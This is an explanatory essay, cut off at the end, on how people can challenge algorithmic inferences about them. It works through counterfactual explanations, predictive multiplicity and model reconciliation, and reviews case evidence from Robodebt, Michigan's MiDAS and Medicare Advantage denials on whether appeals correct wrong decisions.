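A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is wrong about the outcome if the applicant would have repaid. Because the lender can't know this in advance, a refusal can also be judged on the evidence, and it is wrong by that standard if the applicant's true features warranted approval.

Let p(x) be the share of people with features x who repay, and let τ be the threshold. The features warrant approval if p(x) reaches τ. The lender has only a model's estimate of p, written p̂, and the features on file, x̃, which may be wrong. It approves the loan if p̂(x̃) reaches τ. So a decision can be wrong on the evidence because of errors in the model, the file or both.

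Freiesleben and colleagues call the first kind of error normative and the second epistemic. Either can occur without the other. Suppose the invented applicant's two moves were actually made by someone with the same name, and her true features give her a 0.60 chance of repaying. The refusal was then wrong on the evidence, even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted. A lender may also rightly refuse someone with terrible prospects who then wins the lottery and could have repaid everything.

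Both standards are the lender's own. An applicant could also object that a threshold of 0.5 is too strict, but Freiesleben and colleagues set that ethical dispute aside. They expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation, where it helps to show a lender that it has failed by its own standards. This works best when the lender wants to find its mistakes, which it may not if a review costs more than the loan would earn.

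### An error somewhere nearby

Explanations can expose rules that make no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 1,000 German credit records and found a refused applicant who would have got a loan by asking for slightly more money, 1,382 instead of 1,344. The model has clearly made a mistake, but it may not have made it about her. Perhaps she deserved the smaller loan, or perhaps the model should have refused the larger one too. (They had let the tree overfit its training data. It was right about 68% of test cases, when approving everybody would have been right about 70%.)

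They also built an artificial case in which the right answers are known. Each person has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, and the true chance of repayment is x. The threshold is 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x for anyone below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for everyone else.

| x | True chance | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Warranted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refusal | Refusal |
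| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approval | Refusal |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approval | Approval |

Suppose the applicant is at 0.20, and a counterfactual explanation tells her that she would have been approved at 0.26. She objects, rightly, that two people this similar should get the same decision. But the lender should have refused both, so the wrong decision was to approve the person at 0.26.

LIME, the attribution method, proves even less. It runs the model on random points near a person and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The formula's weights show which way each feature pushes the estimate. Near 0.60, the line slopes downwards, so a higher x appears to hurt applicants when it helps them. This shows that the model's estimates are wrong in that region. Yet every decision within 0.1 of that person is correct, because the estimates are all on the right side of the threshold.

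A third method, called anchors, looks for a rule that is enough to determine the model's decision for a person and others with similar data, such as "refuse anyone with two recent moves and an income below 45,000 euros". Someone might hold a conflicting rule, such as "approve anyone with large savings". If that rule is correct and enough of these similar people meet the conditions of both rules, the model must be wrong about some of them, though not necessarily about the person who complained.

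The exception is when the applicant has large savings herself and large savings really are sufficient for approval. Her refusal was then wrong, but her rule establishes this without the anchor. A rule that always holds is hard to find, since large debts can outweigh large savings.

### From suspicion to a review

Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactuals because they only ask whether an explanation shows a possibility of error serious enough to start a review. An absurd counterfactual can meet that standard without justifying a different decision. But most models make errors somewhere, so a lender that opened a review for every nearby error would have to review many sound decisions.

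A counterfactual is most useful as evidence when the error is discrimination. If an employer rejected an applicant but would have interviewed him had he been white, with everything else the same, the applicant has a strong case for a review. His case is no weaker if an extra year of experience, a smaller change, would also have got him the interview.

A person contesting a prediction needs the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were both. Checking each trait separately would miss this. With three yes-or-no traits there are seven combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

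Some counterfactuals need further evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. The counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview would support his complaint of discrimination. He would also have to show that his illness lowered the result and had little bearing on the work, for example with reports from earlier jobs. Another applicant with the same result and counterfactual might have no such reports.

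Counterfactuals are less reliable for finding other errors. If the model's general pattern doesn't fit a person, that person has to know why, as the man with thalassemia did. If a record is false, the person will see the error only if the counterfactual mentions it.

A lender can also choose the counterfactual that suits it. It could truthfully tell the transferred employee that she needed an income of 52,000 euros, which would keep her from asking about the moves. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term from the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who want deciders to give the explanation that best conveys the reasons for their decision. Huang and Grote think this is not enough, because an applicant should be able to contest a rejection if a different race would have changed the result, even if race was not the main reason.

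Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Without a limit, somebody could combine many answers to reconstruct the model or infer private facts about the people in its training data. The limit also means that applicants have to choose what to ask. Someone with five questions could test her most plausible suspicions first, or spread her questions over her finances, history and personal traits. Many people wouldn't know which of their circumstances matter, so Huang and Grote suggest help from case workers who know the model and earlier disputes.

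This would cost money and might reveal business secrets. It could also help people game the model, and Huang and Grote expect already privileged people to be best at that. But the lender would no longer choose which explanation to give.

### Testing a corrected file

Freiesleben and colleagues call such querying what-if access and use it mainly for wrong inputs. The applicant first needs to see her file, because she can't learn what the lender has recorded by querying the model. If the file lists two moves she didn't make, she can enter zero moves and the model will return 0.60.

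The applicant now has a strong argument, because she has proof of her true features and the lender's own model approves a person with those features. To defend the refusal, the lender would have to say that its model is unreliable, which would also undermine its other decisions. The argument assumes that the model gives the right decision for the corrected features, but the applicant doesn't have to prove this because the lender already relies on it.

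She can also use what-if access to check whether a correction is worth pursuing. Removing only one move, for example, would leave her below the threshold. If she entered exactly what was on file and got a different score from the one in her letter, she would have found a fault in the calculation, provided the code that ran her query was working.

Querying the formula helps the transferred employee less, because every answer comes from the formula she is disputing. No number of queries can show that it penalises job transfers too heavily.

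### When equally good models disagree

The lender's developers chose how to prepare the data and what type of model to train, and some steps depended on random numbers. Other choices would have produced models that were just as accurate overall but gave different predictions for particular applicants, which is known as predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that applicants may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have led to approval.

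Suppose the lender repeats its development process 100 times with different choices, and 65 of the models refuse the applicant while 35 approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from this split. Her features warrant either approval or refusal, and nobody knows which:

- if they warrant approval, the 65 models that refuse her are wrong;
- if they warrant refusal, the 35 models that approve her are wrong.

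At least 35 of the 100 models are wrong about her, whatever the truth is. In general, if a share q of the models approves someone, the share that is wrong about that person is at least the smaller of q and 1 − q. This minimum is highest, at 0.5, when the models split evenly.

She can fairly say that the lender's process had a 35% chance of approving her before it picked a model. That makes the refusal look arbitrary, but it doesn't establish that approval was the right answer, or that the refusal has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. If her features warrant refusal, all 65 refusals are correct, including the one she received.

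The bound also assumes that the lender drew the models at random from its normal process and had no good reason to prefer the model it used. Without random drawing, either side could keep training models until it found enough that agreed with it, so Freiesleben and colleagues want the set built without reference to the person's features. With only 100 models, the figure is also an estimate, and sampling error puts the true share that would approve her between about 0.26 and 0.44.

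A lender could remove the disagreement without learning anything about her. If it used the majority vote of 100 models, repeating the whole process would produce a refusal almost every time, and the bound would fall to nearly zero. The more consistent decision might still be wrong.

The bound can also miss errors that all the models share. It assumes correct inputs, so if a person's file contained a namesake's moves, all 100 models might refuse that person. They might all refuse the transferred employee too, since their inputs don't include the reason she moved. Agreement among the models is therefore weak evidence that a refusal was right.

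Equally good models conflict more often in some cases than in others. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to rate inmates' risk of reoffending. They trained new models on records of about 17,500 releases. Models with similar accuracy agreed about individual inmates substantially more often than they would in the theoretical worst case. The study tested only simple models that add up whole-number points, so the result may not hold for more flexible models.

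For the remaining conflicts, Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. A lender could similarly approve anyone whom at least one equally good model approves. That would spare applicants from losing a loan through an arbitrary choice of model, but it would in effect lower the threshold for approval. The lender would also approve more people the more models it trained, so it would have to fix the number of models in advance.

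Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, want developers to tell the organisations that use their systems how much the models' predictions for each person conflict. They argue that the AI Act already calls for information on accuracy for specific persons. Developers could measure the conflict by retraining their models, a method that works for any model type. A bank could then send an applicant whose predictions split 65–35 to a human reviewer and let the software decide the clear cases.

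### What the employer's letter has to prove

The transferred employee's best evidence is her employer's letter, which contains a fact that none of the models includes as an input. The letter is overruling evidence if adding that fact to her known features would change which decision is warranted. She can accept that 0.35 is right for people with her three recorded values and still argue that it is wrong for those who also have such a letter.

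Freiesleben and colleagues base this kind of challenge on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle of total evidence, under which a belief should take account of all the available evidence. In support of the principle, they prove that if a lender knew the true chance of repayment both with and without an extra fact, using the fact would not increase the expected number of wrong outcomes.

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 borrowers who had moved twice, 60 of the 100 whose employers had transferred them repaid, as did 290 of the other 900. A lender that refused all 1,000 would turn away 350 people who would have repaid. If it approved only the transferred borrowers, it would make 40 bad loans and turn away 290 people who would have repaid, for a total of 330 mistakes.

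If we count mistakes, though, the result holds only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a cautious lender requires a 0.8 chance of repayment, and 200 applicants each appear to have a chance of 0.85. It approves them all, and 30 default. A new fact then splits them into 100 people with a chance of 0.95 and 100 with a chance of 0.75. The lender now approves only the first group, of whom 5 default, and refuses 75 people in the second who would have repaid. The extra evidence has raised its mistakes from 30 to 80. The lender is still better off by its own standards, because a threshold of 0.8 treats one default as being as bad as refusing four people who would have repaid.

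The letter proves why she moved, but not that people with such letters repay often enough to reach 0.5. In the invented formula, her total would be 0.4 without the moves, and the moves subtract a full point. She therefore qualifies if transfers warrant no more than 40% of the usual penalty, so she doesn't have to show that they carry no extra risk.

The lender probably has no model that includes reasons for moving, so she has to make the case herself. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation. They think lenders should be most willing to listen when the model performs poorly or is uncertain about the person, because either suggests that the model is missing relevant information.

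The lender may reasonably ask for more than the letter. Applicants will tend to submit the facts that help them, but the principle of total evidence also covers facts that don't. If her new job ends in three months, that is also evidence about whether she will repay.

### Which group should count?

Even if the figures are correct, the applicant and the lender might disagree about which one applies to her. The repayment rate is 35% for all borrowers with two moves and 60% for those with job transfers, and she belongs to both groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

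One reason to choose the narrower group is that it uses more information about her. But the lender could narrow it again, to transferred employees in her industry, and then to those of her age. Eventually the group would contain only her and have no repayment record. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) point out in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that the narrowing has to stop somewhere, and that different stopping points generally give different probabilities.

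Data also cannot reveal a person's true probability behind the group rates. Roth and colleagues compare two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose half the days at random before time began, and it is certain to rain on those days and no others. The weather records would look the same in both. Likewise, a 60% repayment rate could mean that each transferred employee has a 0.60 chance of repaying, or that 60 in 100 were always going to repay and the rest were not.

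A forecast about one person is hard to refute, whereas anyone with the records can check a forecast about a large group by comparing the predicted average with what happened.

### Turning a disagreement into a test

Roth and colleagues use such comparisons to settle disputes between models. Suppose two models differ by more than some margin ε for a share α of the population. Their procedure, called Reconcile, works as follows:

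1. Divide the people in dispute into those for whom the first model gives the higher chance and those for whom the second does. At least one of these groups contains half of the people in dispute.
2. Compare each model's average forecast for a group with the actual average. The two forecasts differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must be off by more than ε/2.
3. Take the largest error, weighted by the size of the group, and shift that model's forecasts for the whole group by the amount it was off.
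4. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε for less than a share α of people.

Each correction lowers a model's average squared error by μ × Δ², where μ is the group's share of the population and Δ is how far off the model was for that group. Since the error can't fall below zero, the procedure has to end.

Suppose a consumer organisation challenges the lender's formula with its own model, and neither side used the 1,000 borrowers' records to build its model. For people with job transfers, the formula predicts that 35% will repay and the organisation's model predicts 55%. For everyone else, the two nearly agree. In the records, 60% of the transferred borrowers repaid, so the lender's forecast was off by 25 percentage points and the organisation's by 5. The lender has to raise its forecast for the group to 60%, which lowers its average squared error by 0.1 × 0.25², or about 0.006. The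 models now differ by only 5 points for this group, which is within a margin of 10 points, so the dispute is over.

The transferred employee would get her loan, and so would others in her position. But the test needs records of why people moved. If the lender has never collected them, neither model can identify the people who were transferred. Roth and colleagues would add the missing fact to the data, which the lender could do for future borrowers but perhaps not for past ones.

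Roth and colleagues' result also implies that two models which disagree substantially about many people can't both be as good as possible, because their disagreement shows where to improve one of them. This challenges the idea that a lender may be stuck with equally good models that conflict, which Freiesleben and colleagues treat as equally justified. In Roth and colleagues' view, models remain in conflict when developers insist on a particular type, such as a formula that only adds up points. On this account, a lender that only reports a 65–35 split has skipped a useful test of whether the disagreement can improve one of its models.

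In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times on five datasets, including German credit records and COMPAS scores. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theory allowed for hundreds or thousands. In nearly every run, the two models' final predictions were within the chosen margin of 0.2 of each other for every person. Typical accuracy improved on every dataset.

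That margin can still change the decision. Two models that put the applicant at 0.42 and 0.58 would count as agreeing, but one would lead to a refusal and the other to an approval. With more than two models, the order of reconciliation also affects the result. On one dataset, reconciling the same kind of collection in different orders gave final squared errors of 0.146 and 0.155. So the procedure removes much of the arbitrariness but leaves some for people near the threshold.

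Roth and colleagues discuss someone they call Kasey, who is among the last 1% on whom two models still disagree. They can't say what Kasey's true probability is. But so few people are in his position that an organisation could send their cases to a panel of experts or give each person the more favourable forecast.

They also describe a model that anyone could contest without building a competing model. Its owner sets aside some records, and a challenger names a group for which the forecasts seem wrong. The owner multiplies the group's share of the population by its average error and must correct the model if the result exceeds a set threshold. Adding a little random noise to each test lets the owner reuse the records for a very large number of challenges. For the transferred borrowers, the result is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. If they made up only 1% of borrowers, it would be 0.0025, which might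 not exceed the threshold. The amount of data helps determine how small a group a lender must take seriously. The proposed right to reasonable inferences does not specify this size. People with rarer circumstances would still need someone to consider their evidence individually.

### Systems that weigh arguments

Some researchers want to build that kind of consideration into the software. In computational argumentation, a program represents a decision as a network of arguments that support or attack one another, and combines their strengths to reach a result. In the loan case, "she has moved twice" would count against approval. "Her employer ordered both moves" would attack that argument and weaken it. The applicant could add the second argument herself, whereas the invented formula has no input for it.

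An earlier tool of this kind, Algocate, generates arguments for and against a decision from the organisation's stated norms. Freiesleben and colleagues consider it sound in principle but hard to use, because someone must write out all the norms in logical form and rank the arguments by strength. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) combines argument networks with language models, with the aim of letting people contest the general model behind the recommendations. Its experiments include treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems that would present competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. The paper is a research agenda, so it can't show whether such systems would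 correct more mistakes.

An argument network would make the dispute about the letter easier to see, but somebody would still have to decide how strongly the letter weakens the argument about the moves. If the lender sets that strength too low, the program will still refuse her after taking the letter into account. She would then need repayment records for people with job transfers to show that the strength was wrong.

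## Do people appeal, and do appeals correct wrong inferences?

Evidence that a prediction is wrong helps only if someone presents it and someone else changes the decision. In the large systems with published figures, most people who receive an unfavourable decision never appeal. Those who do often win, but we can't infer from their results how many of the unappealed decisions were wrong. An organisation can also lose many appeals without changing its method.

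### Averaged incomes in Australia

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only annual figures. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared those figures with the fortnightly reports to find people it had overpaid, going back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). If someone didn't explain a mismatch, the software spread their annual income evenly over the fortnights. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

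This example is invented and simplifies the benefit rules. A casual worker earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. She claims it only while she is out of work.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 600 |
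| Earnings after averaging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | She claimed none | 150 |

She owes nothing, but averaging makes it appear that the government overpaid her by 450 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, or 5,850 dollars in total.

Her annual income of 26,000 dollars is correct, so being able to correct the data would not help her. The mistake is the inference that she earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. That would be true of someone with a steady wage, but such people seldom need unemployment benefits.

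To disprove the debt, she would have needed payslips or bank statements, possibly from years earlier. Some people could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. *Accountability and justice*, which called for a public inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of those people for almost 752 million dollars.

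Some people did appeal, and the tribunal that hears benefit cases ruled against income averaging many times. The department generally didn't appeal these rulings. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with averaged debts rarely heard about them. The appeals corrected individual debts, but the department kept sending out new ones calculated the same way.

The scheme ended after a test case in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at 1.2 billion dollars, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, with 112 million in compensation. In September 2025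 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million in compensation.

Cancelling all the debts helped people who had never appealed. It presumably also wrote off some money that people really owed, since nobody recalculated each debt first.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to handle unemployment insurance claims. When an employer's records didn't match a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't reply, the system could find that she had committed fraud as well as been overpaid. She then had to repay the benefits and could owe a penalty of four times that amount.

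MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. That figure covers only cases that the computer had decided, the Associated Press (2017) reported. People often cite it as the error rate of the whole system, as Dale (2023) did while running the state's unemployment agency.

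The agency then turned to about 28,000 other cases, many of which staff had helped to decide. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Staff had let through many findings that the agency later reversed, but the lower rate suggests that they had caught some of the computer's mistakes, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

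In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, much as Australia had averaged them over a year. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't. Some reversals therefore meant only that the agency couldn't prove fraud. Requiring proof is the right standard for an accusation of fraud, but it means that 47.5% is not the share of accused people who were innocent.

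Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a state audit which found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. A later audit found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they couldn't appeal in time. The 92% reversal rate on appeal was very close to the 93% error rate that the state found when it reviewed the computer's decisions, though staff-assisted cases had a much lower error rate. Nobody could have known from the appeals alone that the reversal rate was so close to the computer's error rate.

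By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

American health insurers publish more recent figures. More than half of the people in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for those aged 65 and over, get their cover from private companies through Medicare Advantage. These companies usually require advance approval, known as prior authorization, for expensive care. A refusal is often based on an inference about the patient, such as that she can recover safely without a stay in a nursing facility.

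Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined 19 insurers' June 2024 decisions on nursing facility care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds the inspector general's figures for two costlier kinds of care.

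| Type of request | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% |

These figures cover decisions by staff as well as decisions that involved software, so they are not error rates for AI. The 80.7% figure includes partial reversals, such as an insurer paying for some of the therapy sessions it had refused.

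The newest figures, for 2025, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that were appealed. The reversal rate may not really have fallen from 80.7%, because the 2025 figure excludes smaller insurers and urgent requests.

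Patients who win an appeal still have to wait for care. Denials delayed the requested care by an average of five to six days, according to the inspector general's figures. Many patients pay a daily charge while they remain in hospital.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Patients and their doctors decide which nursing-facility denials to appeal, and they are more likely to appeal the ones they expect to win, so a reversal rate of 95% doesn't show that nearly every denial was wrong.

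Out of 100 such denials, patients appealed 18 and insurers reversed about 17. No appeal tested the other 82. Suppose that the appeals themselves all came out correctly. If the other 82 denials were justified, about 17% of all denials were wrong. If none of them were justified, about 99% were wrong. In general, if a share a of people appeal and a share r of them win, the error rate lies between

a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

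For all services in 2024, that gives a range from 9% to 98%. Appeal figures can't narrow it further, however many appeals there are.

To estimate how many decisions are wrong, someone has to review a random sample that includes decisions nobody appealed. The inspector general's office did this for its 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. It drew 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019 and removed the ineligible ones. Coding experts checked the files against Medicare's rules, and doctors judged medical necessity where it was relevant. The office estimated that 13% of the denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules.

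In the same year, more than eight in ten appeals succeeded. The two results are compatible because only 7.5% of denials led to an appeal. Out of 1,000 denials, 75 people would have appealed and a little over 60 would have won. By the reviewers' standard, 130 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. Even if every successful appeal had corrected one of those, nearly 70 wrong denials would have remained in place. (The two sets of figures cover slightly different insurers and periods, so this is only a rough estimate.)

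The 13% figure is also limited because the reviewers used the records that insurers had given them, whereas a patient who appeals can add a document that her doctor forgot to send. If the appeal succeeds because of that document, it corrects the outcome without showing that the insurer misjudged the original file.

Insurers may also have reasons to reverse a denial on appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF points out that being overruled by the reviewer would hurt the insurer's public quality rating, so the insurer may prefer to approve the care when few people appeal.

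This pressure may nevertheless make appeals more effective. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Of the three programmes, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld denials to an outside reviewer. The inspector general's office has suggested that this difference may help explain the gap, although the programmes also serve different patients.

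### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owns naviHealth, which handles requests for care after a hospital stay. naviHealth's nH Predict tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of similar patients and forecasts how long they will need care. Patients and the families of patients who have died are suing UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota.

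The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth let a tool's forecasts override doctors, punished employees who departed from them, and knew that the tool had a 90% error rate. But the complaint bases the 90% on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, which can't establish the error rate for all patients. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, citing a study of marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. For nursing-facility admissions in Medicare Advantage, the inspector general found an appeal rate of 18%.

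UnitedHealth denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Its subsidiary Optum says that nH Predict only helps plan care and that qualified doctors make the decisions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

Official investigations have established facts about the denials, but not about the tool's accuracy. The inspector general found that naviHealth denied 14% of requests for nursing-facility admission, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97% of them. A Senate inquiry found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. These findings make the plaintiffs' account more plausible, but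 they don't separate the effect of the forecasts from that of naviHealth's staff and policies.

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed, as DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025) explains. UnitedHealth's policies promised that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs could win by proving that software made them instead, without the court having to decide whether the forecasts were accurate. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from first going through every stage of the Medicare appeals process.

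In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, including its analyses of nH Predict and the performance reviews of employees who handled these requests. No court has yet decided what part the tool played in anyone's denial. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may move, since the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended an earlier deadline in September and asked both sides to propose further changes.

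The plaintiffs also allege that when a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth immediately requested new medical records and began the process again. If that is true, a patient could win several appeals and still have to keep appealing for as long as she needed care.

### Proving one's age to a website

An adult whom a website mistakes for a child has a simpler case, because she can prove her age, as ChatGPT users can. YouTube introduced a similar system in the United States in August 2025. It estimates age from signals such as what a person watches and how long she has had her account. If the estimate is under 18, YouTube turns off personalised advertising and restricts some videos. An adult can reverse this with an identity document, a credit card or a selfie.

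Neither company said, when it announced its system, how many adults the system misjudges or how many of them appeal. If a service with 100 million adult users misjudged just 1% of them, a million adults would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. Many might not notice the restrictions, or might decide that removing them wasn't worth sending a copy of their passport. The company couldn't tell these adults from real teenagers, since neither group would appeal.

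The proof can also expose more private information than the original guess did. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that intruders had broken into a customer service contractor's systems. The intruders may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor had been using to review appeals about age.

A selfie reveals less than a passport, but software that estimates a person's age from one is making another inference. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best program's estimates from visa photos were off by 3.1 years on average. That is accurate enough to clear most 40-year-olds, but a 19-year-old could easily fail the check and have to send a document after all.

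### Who appeals, and what they want

Appeal rates can differ widely even within one programme. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, patients appealed 1.6% of denials by Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% of denials by CVS Health. Doctors can appeal for their patients, so the rate partly depends on whether a doctor or hospital has the time and a financial reason to appeal. Credit applicants usually have nobody comparable to appeal for them.

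*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) examines how people pursue claims to land in rural India and to affordable housing in American cities. People faced serious barriers to contesting decisions and often depended on intermediaries who knew how the system worked. The study concerned public services in general and didn't measure how often appeals succeed. But it suggests that a right to contest an inference will mostly help people who already have support, unless somebody also pays for advisers.

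Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge the fairness of a loan decision made by an algorithm. They varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process, whether she could contest the result and how much was at stake. People thought the applicant had been informed more fairly when she got an explanation, and they thought the procedure was fairer when she could contest the result. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

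Two other studies found a clear preference for human reviewers. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. Lyons, Miller and Velloso found the same preference for human review in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review over Algorithmic Review* (2023).

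These results may not conflict with those of Yurrita and colleagues. An applicant may care little whether an employee oversaw the original decision, but want a person to listen once she has something to say. Participants in the 2022 study thought the fairest process was one in which their situation would be fully understood and a favourable outcome was likely, but a lender can't promise both to everyone.

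All three experiments measured opinions about hypothetical decisions. An applicant might find a review fair even if the reviewer never corrected a mistake, so lenders should not use satisfaction scores as evidence that their appeals work.

### Do reviewers depart from the model?

A human reviewer who won't disagree with the model can't help the transferred employee. Recent experiments suggest that many people follow a model's recommendations even when it is plainly biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

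Professionals did no better in a larger experiment for the European Commission's research service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

Experienced staff handling real cases have sometimes noticed a model's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the call and other records about the family.

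Overriding an algorithm doesn't always improve the decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined American judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and were more likely to use relevant information it lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

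A reviewer therefore seems most useful when she has reliable information that the model didn't use. The hotline staff had such information, while participants in the hiring experiment had little besides the applications and the recommendations. The letter from the transferred employee's employer is also information the model didn't use, and it gives a reviewer a better reason to depart from the score than a general feeling that the applicant is trustworthy.

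None of these four studies tested appeals directly. They looked at people making a first decision with a model's advice, before anyone had argued that the advice was wrong. An applicant who points to a specific mistake may get more attention. But a reviewer who works for the lender may be reluctant to reverse a colleague's decision. Medicare Advantage's higher reversal rate suggests that she might look more carefully if an outsider were going to check her answer.

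## Do people have a moral claim to challenge inferences about them?

Reviews cost money, and a reviewer may simply agree with the model. If people have a moral claim to challenge inferences about them, an organisation that ignores a challenge wrongs them whether or not it breaks a law. The writers who defend such a claim do not all have the same one in mind. The transferred employee could be claiming any of these:

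- a true conclusion: the lender should refuse her only if she really would not repay;
- a justified conclusion: the lender should refuse her only on good enough evidence;
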